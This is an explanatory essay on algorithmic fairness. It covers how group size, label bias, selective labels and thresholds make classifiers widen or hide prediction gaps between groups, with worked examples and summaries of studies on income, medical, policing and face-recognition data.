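The two groups were the same size in the experiments with inverted images, but in most real records one group is smaller. The smaller group has less influence on training, so the model may make more errors about its members. Whether those errors widen the prediction gap depends on their direction.

### Weighting by group size

Training usually minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. In their study of schoolwork, Wang and colleagues split this average by group:

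average loss = comparison group's share × its average loss + protected group's share × its average loss

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the gradient determines the direction and size of each step. It splits in the same way:

gradient = comparison group's share × its gradient + protected group's share × its gradient

Suppose the protected group makes up 5% of the data. If the two groups' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the protected group's gradient must be more than 19 times as large as the other group's before a step favours the protected group. If the gradients point in the same direction, a step that helps one group also helps the other, so the small share does no harm.

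In an invented example, 900 people from the comparison group and 100 from the protected group apply for a training scheme. The protected group took the entrance test in their second language. The people who would finish the scheme are those who scored at least 60 in the comparison group and at least 50 in the protected group. In the comparison group, 50% scored 60 or more and another 10% scored between 50 and 59. In the protected group, 20% scored 60 or more and another 20% scored between 50 and 59. The label rates are therefore 50% and 40%, a gap of 0.10.

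| Cut-off for everyone | Errors in comparison group | Errors in protected group | Total errors | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0.20 |

A cut-off of 60 makes the fewest errors. All 20 are false negatives in the protected group, and they make the gap between the groups three times as large as it is in the labels. With 500 people in each group, a cut-off of 60 would cause 100 errors and a cut-off of 50 would cause half as many, so 50 would be best. The errors would then be false positives in the comparison group, and the gap would still be twice as large as in the labels. A model given each applicant's first language could use a cut-off of 50 for the protected group and 60 for the comparison group, and make no errors.

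If the protected group needed 70 to finish the scheme, a cut-off of 60 could cause only false positives in that group, which would narrow the gap or reverse it.

Equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equal accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a linear model that serves two groups. Examples from either group improve the shared coefficients, so a small group benefits from the large one's data. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the limited sample raises expected loss by the same amount in each, however unequal their sizes.

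### Three sources of unequal errors

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's expected error into three parts. It uses "discrimination" to mean a difference in error between groups, not the prediction gap.

| Part | Where the errors come from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The form of the model suits the group badly, like a straight line fitted to a curve | A more flexible model |
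| Variance | The model depends on which people happened to be in the training data | More examples |
| Noise | The features do not settle the outcome, so even the best possible classifier errs | More informative features |

If we trained a model on each of many random samples of the same size, the main prediction for a person would be the one that most of the models made. Bias arises where the main prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal classifier's. Variance is how often individual models differ from the main prediction.

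Suppose 70% of the people with certain features have label 1, and 80% of the models predict 1 for them. The best prediction is 1, which is wrong 30% of the time, so the noise is 0.30. The main prediction is also 1, so the bias is 0. The variance is 0.20, because 20% of the models predict 0. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. This is less than the sum of noise and variance, because the models that predict 0 are right for the 30% of people with label 0. The theorem accounts for this by multiplying the noise by 0.6, the share of models that make the best prediction minus the share that do not: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.38.

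The difference in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. If the noise differs, a model can have equal expected errors for both groups only if it gets more information or adds bias or variance. Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for making models fairer offset a difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance. They consider this hard to justify in medicine or criminal justice if collecting more data could reduce the errors.

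"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" shows that more training data can reduce differences in error rates between groups, up to a point. Its experiments used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict incomes above $50,000 from US census records. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the difference in false negative rates between women and men by 40%. Extrapolating the curve gave an estimated difference of 0.04 with unlimited data, and 0.08 for false positive rates. One method of estimating noise, the error that even the best classifier would make with the same features, gave 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The features may therefore predict income less accurately for men, who are the larger group.

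Group size was also a poor guide to accuracy when Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Black patients had a much higher error than Hispanic patients, even though the two groups had similar death rates of about 11% and 10%.

A difference in error rates can also be misleading about how the prediction gap changes. On the full census data, the model narrowed the gap between men and women slightly, even though its false negative rate was 45% for women and 39% for men. About 31% of men but only 11% of women earned more than $50,000, so the false negatives were about 12% of all men and 5% of all women. The false positives were about 8% and 3%. By the error-bias identity, the gap changed by (0.08 − 0.12) − (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.02.

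### When more examples make no difference

If scarcity were the main cause of unequal errors, removing members of a group from the training data should make them worse. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven data sets. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data. These are four of their results for the gap in true positive rates:

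| Data and disadvantaged group | Nobody removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| US incomes, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Removing 80% of the group made almost no difference to three of these gaps. Removing the whole group widened the gap for women in both data sets but narrowed it for unmarried people. Ceccon and colleagues report that the prediction gap followed broadly the same pattern, and they conclude that research has overemphasised underrepresentation. Their result is less surprising for large data sets, where a group can be a small share of the data and still have many examples. Removing 80% of the women from the income data, for instance, still leaves well over a thousand.

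In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) explain why a group's share of the training data matters for some groups and not for others. They further trained models that already performed a task, using eleven mixtures of data. A given group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, while the total number of examples stayed the same. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them.

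Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data: the group was rare in the original data, the model was initially worse at it, or one label was much more common in it. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally when their labels were the same. A test that involved telling odd handwritten digits from even ones illustrates why. A network that had learned from red digits could also classify green ones, because colour is irrelevant. A network trained mainly on digits below 5 did badly on the higher ones, because it still had to learn which of those shapes were odd.

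Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit for models whose internal representation stays fixed while the final layer learns. They measure the separation between groups by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each label, then:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The limit guarantees that any change in the groups' shares of the training data matters little when ε is small. It does not prove that the shares matter when ε is large, but experiments provide evidence for that. In two large X-ray models, the type of procedure and the angle of the image separated the data most. Balancing the training data by those characteristics raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

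### Late learning

Even when a small group's examples contain a distinctive pattern, a model may learn it late in training. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) divide the total loss into a majority part and a minority part. They then compare the weight settings where the gradient of the total loss is zero with those where the gradient of the majority's loss alone is zero.

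Their first theorem pairs each full solution with exactly one majority-only solution, and limits the distance between them:

distance ≤ 4τ / δ

Here τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is the minimum curvature of the majority's loss near its solutions. The theorem requires τ to be small compared with δ. The minority's part of the loss shrinks with its share of the data, so a smaller minority brings the two solutions closer. In linear regression, the solutions also tend to be closer when the minority's features vary less.

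A second theorem shows that a training step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss, except in small regions around the majority-only solutions. The model therefore learns mostly about the majority until it comes close to one of these solutions. It may then take a long time to leave that region because the gradient there is tiny.

Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, x. With a minority that counts for a hundredth as much as the majority, the loss is:

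loss = x² / 2 + 0.01 × (x − 1)² / 2

The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0, the minority's at x = 1 and the total at x = 0.0099. If training starts at x = −2 and each step is 0.01 times the gradient, it takes about 520 steps to reach 0 and about 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance of 0.0099. The extra steps reduce the minority's loss by only 2%, because a single weight cannot suit both groups. A neural network has millions of weights, so a small change in them might correct many predictions about the minority without spoiling those about the majority.

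Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, to tell cars from trucks using a dataset in which about 3% of the images were cars. They first trained the network on the trucks alone, then continued with all the images until the weights settled. Over 30 runs, the second stage took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the data, but changed the weights by only 0.6%.

This is close to a worst case, because the network started from a solution that ignored cars. In another test, a network with random starting weights reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 epochs and 99% on the minority after 140. The minority in both tests was one of the two labels, so they show how slowly a network learns a rare label, which is different from learning about a small group whose members have both labels.

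A test on the census data comes closer to the problem of unequal treatment. The minority group was high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training data. A neural network took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on these women as to reach 90% overall. They all have label 1, so accuracy on them is the true positive rate for women.

These times refer to accuracy on the training data, and the gains may not carry over to new people. Bachoc and colleagues also trained boosted decision trees on the census data. As they added trees, accuracy on high-earning women rose from 55% to 85% in the training data. In the test data it rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stopped improving, while overall test accuracy fell by one percentage point. After the early improvement, adding trees mainly fitted the model to the particular women in the training data. More data or better features might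 have improved accuracy on other high-earning women.

### One model or two

Instead of training one model on everyone, a developer could train a separate model for each group. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* compares the two approaches through a ratio:

amplification = difference between the groups' test errors with one shared model / difference with separate models

A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model makes the errors more unequal. The paper's main result is a formula for each group's expected test error when the groups share a model trained by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The error depends on each group's share of the data, the spread of its features, the noise in its labels and the true relation between its features and labels. It also depends on the strength of the penalty and the numbers of features, parameters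 and examples. A matching formula gives the expected test error when each group has a separate model.

The formulas assume normally distributed features and become exact as the numbers of examples, features and parameters grow in fixed proportion. They closely predicted simulation results, in which the ratio could exceed 1 even when neither group had few examples. With more features than examples, models with many parameters amplified the difference. This amplification was strongest when the two numbers were similar.

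Longer training generally increased amplification when the model had more parameters than examples. When it had fewer, longer training generally made the difference in errors between groups smaller than it was with separate models. This complicates the advice of Bachoc and colleagues, who recommend larger networks and longer training to help a minority, though they acknowledge that very large models can also learn accidental patterns.

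A shared model can also make errors more equal. In the paper's experiment, networks had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and the digits were coloured red or green at random. In the training data, 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had the wrong label. Separate networks for the two colours had very different test errors. A shared network had similar errors for both, because it could learn the shapes from the red digits and apply them to the green ones.

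The extra errors on green digits did not have to create a prediction gap, because the false positives and false negatives could have cancelled out. The theorems of Bachoc and colleagues are about the loss and the weights, so they do not establish what happens to the prediction gap.

### Marking English learners' answers

Wang and colleagues measured the prediction gap. Their five science questions each had about 200,000 answers, about 30,000 of them from English learners. They kept only 1% of the training data, to imitate a school test with few answers, and left the test data at full size. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the human marks, and repeated each experiment ten times.

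At this size, the training data for each question contained about 210 answers by English learners, and only about 5 to 25 of them had earned the top mark. Wang and colleagues argue that models with so few examples learn to associate good answers with the way other pupils write. This would explain why the gap in top marks widened on all five questions.

They tried to correct this by adding 20 top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data for each question. In their own method, BRIDGE, the language model GPT-4o took the scientific content of a good answer by another pupil and rewrote it in the style of an English learner. A second model then discarded any rewrites that looked artificial. For comparison, they also added real answers from the unused data, duplicates of answers already in the training data, and paraphrases of those answers. The table shows the average change in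 the gap from the human marks to the model's marks:

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Duplicates | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | −0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0088 | 0.0121 | 0.0132 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0036 | 0.0075 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0200 | 0.0223 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0131 | 0.0119 | 0.0142 | 0.0050 |

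BRIDGE reduced amplification on four questions and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The reduction was statistically significant on questions 1 and 5 but inconclusive on question 3. On question 4, amplification rose from 0.0156 to 0.0170 with BRIDGE, and by the same amount with real answers. This rise is small compared with the variation between runs, but there is no sign that 20 more examples helped.

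Adding 20 top-scoring answers also changes the label gap in the training data. On the question with the fewest such answers, it would raise the share of English learners with top marks from about 2% to 11%. A model might give English learners more top marks just because it saw more English learners with top marks in training. But the duplicates change the label gap by the same amount and helped much less than BRIDGE on questions 1 and 5, which suggests that BRIDGE's new wording also helped.

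Wang and colleagues did not train the same models on all the data for comparison, so their experiment does not show how much of the amplification came from having few examples. Top marks are rare among English learners, so a model that always chooses the most likely mark could give them too few top marks even with unlimited examples.

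## When does a model hide the gap?

If a label is rare enough, a model that always chooses the most likely answer never predicts it for anyone. The prediction gap is then zero, however unequal the labels are.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a foundation for research grants. The committee funds 40% of the applicants who have published before and none of the others. 300 of the men and 100 of the women have published, so 120 men and 40 women get grants, a label gap of 0.08. A model whose only input is whether an applicant has published gives nobody a score above 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts a refusal for everyone, so its predictions have no gap.

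This model is 92% accurate, and no rule based on publication makes fewer errors. But it lowers women's success rate from 4% to zero. By the error-bias identity, the gap shrinks because the false negatives are 12% of all men and only 4% of all women. The scores still average 0.12 for men and 0.04 for women, which preserves the whole difference. If the foundation lowered the threshold to 0.3, the model would approve everyone who has published, and the gap would be 0.20.

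One-answer models are easy to recognise because their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people with label 1 and the accuracy on people with label 0, is always 0.5. Some common measures also become undefined, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* notes. Precision, the share of approved applicants whose label is 1, is zero divided by zero when a model approves nobody. Other measures still work, but a rare label affects some more than others. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) finds that comparisons of precision or true positive rates are more sensitive to it than comparisons of accuracy.

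A model can also give everyone in a subgroup the same prediction while distinguishing between people elsewhere. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a subgroup in which its consistency rule required between 2 and 67 positive predictions, but a decision tree and a neural network made none. The paper says the likely cause is regularisation, the use of penalties to keep a model simple, which can stop it from learning differences within small subgroups.

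### Missing information

A model that distinguishes between people can still have a misleadingly small gap if it lacks the features that account for the difference between groups. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, leaving out sex cut the gap in average scores from 0.30 to 0.08. This is an improvement if the loan officer preferred men to women with the same length of service. But suppose the label were repayment, and men repaid more often than women with the same service for a reason the bank had not recorded. The model would then underestimate the men, and the bank would turn away more men who would have repaid.

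In medicine, these errors can fall on the patients who most need care. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. Their models predicted whether the cancer would return, and flagged anyone with a three-year risk above 5%. Such a flag could bring closer follow-up. The shares of patients flagged in this table follow from the paper's recurrence and error rates:

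| | White patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Flagged by the model without race | 72% | 72% |
| Recurrences it missed | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Flagged by the model with race | 67% | 78% |
| Recurrences it missed | 7.9% | 9.2% |

Without race as an input, the model flagged Hispanic and white patients at almost the same rate, but it missed a much larger share of the recurrences among Hispanic patients (roughly 15 of 122, compared with 7 of 214 among white patients). The numbers of missed recurrences are small, so the difference is uncertain. With race as an input, the gap in flag rates was about three times the gap in recurrence rates, and the model missed similar shares of recurrences in the two groups.

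Including race mostly redistributed the errors. The share of recurrences missed among all patients hardly changed (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it), and the model flagged more Hispanic patients who had no recurrence. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against the unnecessary flags. Net benefit for Hispanic patients rose slightly when the model included race, but it was higher still when every Hispanic patient was flagged. Giving everyone the same answer can work better than using a model when missing a case is far more harmful than an extra test.

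Missing information can even reverse a gap. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) predicted bowel cancer in 77,836 adults, 69.1% of them Black. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the white participants developed it. A family history of the disease predicted cancer among white participants but not among Black participants, probably because it was recorded less reliably for them. Having no recorded family history was therefore less reassuring for a Black participant, but a model without race had to treat it the same way for everyone.

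When that model ranked people by risk, 66.1% of the top half were Black. That works out to about 48% of Black participants and 55% of white participants being placed in the top half, although Black participants had the higher cancer rate. With race included, the figures were about 54% and 41%. Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help if the model overfits or if the label is biased. When the label is biased, a model that uses race can reproduce the bias more closely.

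Image models also dampened the bias in the blended photographs when the group was barely visible.

### A smaller average and larger subgroup gaps

Liu and colleagues trained a decision tree, a Bayesian network, a neural network, a logistic regression and a support vector machine on each of their four data sets. Their overall score averages the gaps within subgroups of similar people, weighted by subgroup size, so it can fall while some of those gaps grow.

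On the US census data, the overall score was slightly lower for the models than for the labels, but the largest gap in any subgroup rose from 0.29 in the labels to between 0.56 and 0.63 in the predictions. The subgroup with the largest gap also varied. It contained 21% of the people for the labels, and 10% or 1% for the predictions.

The models concentrated the discrimination in fewer subgroups. Every subgroup had a score above 0.05 in the labels, but in the predictions only about a third of the people were in subgroups above that level, and the average score there was 0.46 to 0.49. That is enough to account for the whole overall score, so the gaps among everyone else must have averaged close to zero. This is probably because the models predicted low incomes for almost everyone in the poorer subgroups, which removed the gap there, while the threshold widened it in the richer ones.

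The Bayesian network shows how much the result varied between data sets:

| Data | Overall score, labels | Overall score, model | Worst subgroup, labels | Worst subgroup, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Canadian incomes | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| German credit | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| US reoffending | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

In one subgroup of the Canadian data, with roughly 20,000 people, almost everyone on one side of the comparison got the favourable prediction and almost nobody on the other side did. The overall score still suggests that the model almost eliminated discrimination, because this subgroup is 3% of the data and adds only 0.03 × 0.98 ≈ 0.03 to the average. The worst subgroup improved in the German and reoffending data, but the original extremes came from groups of 5 and 11 people, so they mean little.

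All these figures describe predictions for the people Liu and colleagues trained the models on, so the gaps may differ for new people. This matters more for the German data, with 1,000 people and more than 20 features, than for the US and Canadian data, with tens or hundreds of thousands of people and about ten yes-or-no features.

### Two ways to score zero

The support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes, scored exactly 0 on the Canadian, German and reoffending data. Liu and colleagues say these models made so many errors that they predicted the same label for everyone. They are right about the German data, in which 30% of applicants had been refused credit. The model approved everyone, so it was wrong about 30% of them. The decision tree shows the same pattern on that data, with a score of 0, an error rate of 30% and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

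The explanation does not fit the Canadian data. The rarer label belongs to 34% of people, so a model that always predicted the more common label would be wrong for 34% of people and have a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The support vector machine was wrong for 28% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.69, so it must have predicted both labels.

Lemma 5 of the paper may explain this zero better. If a model uses only the characteristics that define the subgroups, everyone in a subgroup gets the same prediction, and the gap in every subgroup is 0. The Canadian model could also use age, sex and other features, but it may have given them too little weight to change any decision. Gaps in opposite directions cannot have cancelled out, because the worst subgroup's score was also 0.

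Under Lemma 5, a model of this kind counts as non-discriminatory, but that is true only if the characteristics that define the subgroups justify unequal treatment. The college that accepted everyone with programming experience and nobody else also used such a model. It accepted men and women at the same rate within each experience group, but overall it accepted 70% of the men and 30% of the women.

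### False matches among Black women

A bank could approve only men at one branch and only women at another, and have no overall gap between men and women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. It also arises unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each protected attribute separately, but left substantial gaps between groups defined by several attributes at once.

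Recent evidence comes from the face-recognition software that British police use to search photographs of people taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts its use at around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,914 of the searches, the database contained no picture of the person, so any match was false. With a threshold of 0.8 for the similarity score, these were the shares of such searches that returned a match:

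| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

An auditor who examined sex and ethnicity separately would find no rate above 5.5%. The rate for Black women was nearly twice that, and the rate for Black men was lower than the average for all men. The people at risk are those in the database whom the software wrongly lists as candidates, and most of them are in the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. Officers must check the candidates before acting.

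Raising the threshold to 0.9 stopped the software from returning false matches for any group when the person was absent from the database. The difference between groups then appeared in searches for people who were in the database. The software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

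Examining more subgroups also produces more gaps due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* therefore counts a subgroup's gap only if a confidence interval distinguishes it from sampling noise. In the face-recognition test, the difference between Black women and Black men easily meets this standard, but the difference between Asian women and Asian men does not. Kearns and colleagues instead weight each gap by the size of the subgroup because, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains, many subgroups are too small to give reliable rates. Weighting reduces the influence of noise, but it would also reduce the Canadian subgroup's gap from 0.98 to 0.03.

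### Signs of a hidden gap

A prediction gap of zero is compatible with very different treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the officer approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Each of these models removes the gap of 0.2:

| Model | Men approved | Women approved | TPR − FPR, men | TPR − FPR, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves half of each group at random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
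| Copies the officer but refuses 20 more men | 40 | 40 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Copies the officer but approves 20 more women | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0.67 |

When TPR − FPR is zero, the model's decisions carry no information about the labels, as with the first two models. The third model's decisions are informative, but its approval rate for women is still 40%. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", meaning that the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing directly. An auditor can detect it by looking at each group's approval rate as well as the difference between them.

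Smola and Smola prove a limit that helps to trace where a gap has gone. In each group:

size of (TPR − FPR) ≤ (prediction gap + error-rate gap) / label gap

The label, prediction and error-rate gaps are all absolute values. The error-rate gap is the difference between the groups in true positive rate (TPR) or in false positive rate (FPR), whichever is larger. If the label gap is 0.2, the prediction gap is 0.02 and the error-rate gap is 0.04, then TPR − FPR is at most 0.3, so the model is not very informative. If a model has the same label gap and no prediction gap, but TPR − FPR is 0.7, its error-rate gap must be at least 0.14. The auditor can then find out which group has the extra errors.

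Fairea offers another check when a developer has changed a model to reduce its gap. It replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the same label. Replacing half of them halves the gap on average, so a worthwhile change should reduce the gap as much while losing less accuracy. According to *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023), most existing methods for reducing bias have a poor trade-off by this standard.

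The choice of accuracy measure matters. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) avoids measures that concern only one label, because some of them improve as more people get the majority label. Plain accuracy can fail too. The foundation's most accurate rule was to refuse everyone, so no fairer rule based on publication could have been more accurate. Balanced accuracy would have exposed the problem with that rule.

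Only the last of the four loan models approves more women without refusing anyone the officer approved. Its 20 extra approvals all count as false positives when measured against the officer's decisions. They correct the officer's mistakes if those women would have repaid their loans, and are new mistakes if they wouldn't have. We can't tell which from the labels, because they record only the officer's decisions.

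## What if the labels record biased human decisions?

Judging the bank's model by whether borrowers repay involves three gaps between men and women, in the true outcome, the label and the prediction. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay a loan. The officer approves all 60 of the men who would repay but only 40 of the women who would, and refuses everyone else.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
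|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (true outcome) | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Officer approved (label) | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Model A copies the officer | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Model B approves everyone who would repay | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Model A matches every label but refuses 20 women who would repay.

The counting behind the error-bias identity works for any two yes-or-no facts about the same people. Treating the officer's decision as a prediction of repayment gives:

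prediction gap = true gap + error bias of the labels + error bias of the model

This is 0 + 0.20 + 0 for Model A and 0 + 0.20 − 0.20 for Model B. Someone who has only labels and predictions can calculate the last term. They can also calculate the sum of the first two, which is the label gap, but not each one separately.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls a related problem the "biased ruler effect". It studies models that outline objects in pictures, and measures how much better their outlines are for one group than for another. In a set of celebrity photographs, as label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The gap measured against corrupted labels was therefore too large at 50% corruption and too small at 75%.

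### Biased labels and thresholds

*How to be fair?* (2024) analyses label bias that depends only on a person's group and correct label. Among people with the same features, the recorded rate is then a linear function of the true rate:

recorded rate = true rate × (1 − share of 1s changed to 0) + (1 − true rate) × share of 0s changed to 1

A threshold can turn a small bias of this kind into a large one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same features, and 60 of each would repay. The officer approves all 60 of those men but only 48 of those women, and refuses everyone else, so the recorded approval rates are 60% and 48%. A model trained on these decisions, with sex as an input and a threshold of 0.5, approves all the men and none of the women. The gap between men and women is 0 in true repayment rates, 0.12 in the labels and 1 in the predictions.

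This may help to explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels harmed fairness considerably more than removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data did. When they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, the group's true positive rate fell in all their data sets.

A model can copy a bias against a group only if its inputs indicate who belongs to that group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then raised men's scores by b points on average and lowered women's by the same amount. Their model received test scores, similar facts and text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of essays,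 letters and other documents), but not the applicant's gender.

To measure the model's bias, they produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other cues. They proved that, for an ideal predictor:

male version's advantage = advantage with unbiased scores + 2b × change in the probability that the applicant is a man

Changing the cues shifted this probability by 91 percentage points, so gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings. At b = 2.5, the formula gives male versions an advantage of −0.67 + 5 × 0.912 = 3.9 points. When the model admitted the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell to nearly zero.

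The −0.67 means that the model favoured female versions when the scores were unbiased. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings miss some qualities that matter for admission and are correlated with gender, so the model uses gender as a substitute. By the same formula, a bias of about 0.37 points against women would cancel this effect, and the test would find nothing wrong. They suggest that missing information about candidates could also explain why a well-known hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blamed on biased hiring records.

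### When police search the wrong people

Prejudice can also determine whose outcomes are recorded, even if every recorded outcome is correct. For example, police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search them. Labels that exist only for people an earlier decision-maker selected are called selective labels.

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer knows a pedestrian's race, some facts that will be recorded, such as age and location, and some that won't, such as how the person behaves. The officer uses all of these to correctly estimate the probability that the pedestrian has contraband. Finding contraband gives the officer a payoff of 1, and searching anyone reduces the payoff by c. Prejudice adds a payoff of τ (tau) for searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches white pedestrians whose estimated probability is at least c, and Black pedestrians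 whose estimated probability is at least c − τ. A data scientist then trains a model on the people searched, using race and the recorded facts to predict contraband. Lower predictions are better for the pedestrian.

Here is an invented example with 300 Black and 300 white pedestrians whose recorded facts are identical. In each group, the officer's estimate is 10% for 100 people, 30% for another 100 and 50% for the rest, so the true rate is 30%. The cost c is 0.45. The last three columns give the average risk that three different models would predict:

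| | People searched | Contraband found | Trained only on people searched | Predicts the search itself | Counts the unsearched as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, τ = 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Black, τ = 0.20 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| Black, τ = 0.40 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| White, any τ | 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 17% |

An unbiased officer searches only the most suspicious people, so a model trained on those searches overestimates the risk of everyone else. A prejudiced officer also searches less suspicious Black pedestrians, which reduces the overestimate for Black pedestrians and leaves it unchanged for white ones. At τ = 0.20, a rule that searched anyone with a predicted risk of at least 45% would search every white pedestrian and no Black ones.

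The general proof takes a few steps. Let μ be the true rate among Black pedestrians with given recorded facts, and let u be the officer's estimate for one of them minus μ. The officer searches if μ + u is at least c − τ, which means that u is at least c − τ − μ. Since the estimates are correct, the share of searched people who have contraband equals their average estimate:

prediction = μ + average u among people with u ≥ c − τ − μ

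A larger τ lowers the cut-off for u. Anyone newly searched has a lower u than everyone already searched, so the average u among those searched falls, or stays the same if nobody is added. The cut-off for white pedestrians does not depend on τ, so their predictions do not change. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

The theorem compares a more prejudiced officer with a less prejudiced one. It does not show that the model is fair, or that it favours Black pedestrians over white ones. If Black pedestrians had a higher true rate than white pedestrians with the same recorded facts, the model might still select them for search more often.

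The other two models inherit the officer's bias. The lower cut-off for Black pedestrians means that a larger share of them are searched, so a model that predicts searches gives them higher scores. If the data scientist instead counts everyone unsearched as innocent, extra searches can raise a group's recorded rate of contraband but never lower it, because the number of people counted stays the same. In both cases prejudice changes the label, whereas in the first model it changes only who is in the training data. At τ = 0.40, the last model correctly estimates how often Black pedestrians carry contraband but underestimates the rate for white pedestrians, so it shows a gap of 13 percentage points between two groups whose true rates are equal.

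Labels of these kinds are common. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring models often predict past hiring decisions, and that some medical models count a missing outcome as zero. The pymetrics system learns from current employees, so its labels also come close to recording employers' decisions.

### The New York simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on New York's "stop, question and frisk" records for 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, so they knew whether police had found contraband in each case. They trained a logistic regression on part of these data to predict contraband from recorded facts and the officer's stated reason for the stop.

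In the remaining data, they treated a search as if it had never happened when its predicted risk was below a threshold that differed by race. They always kept half the searches, but varied the share of those that were of Black pedestrians from 80% to 95%. They then trained the three types of model without the stated reasons, which stood in for the information only an officer sees.

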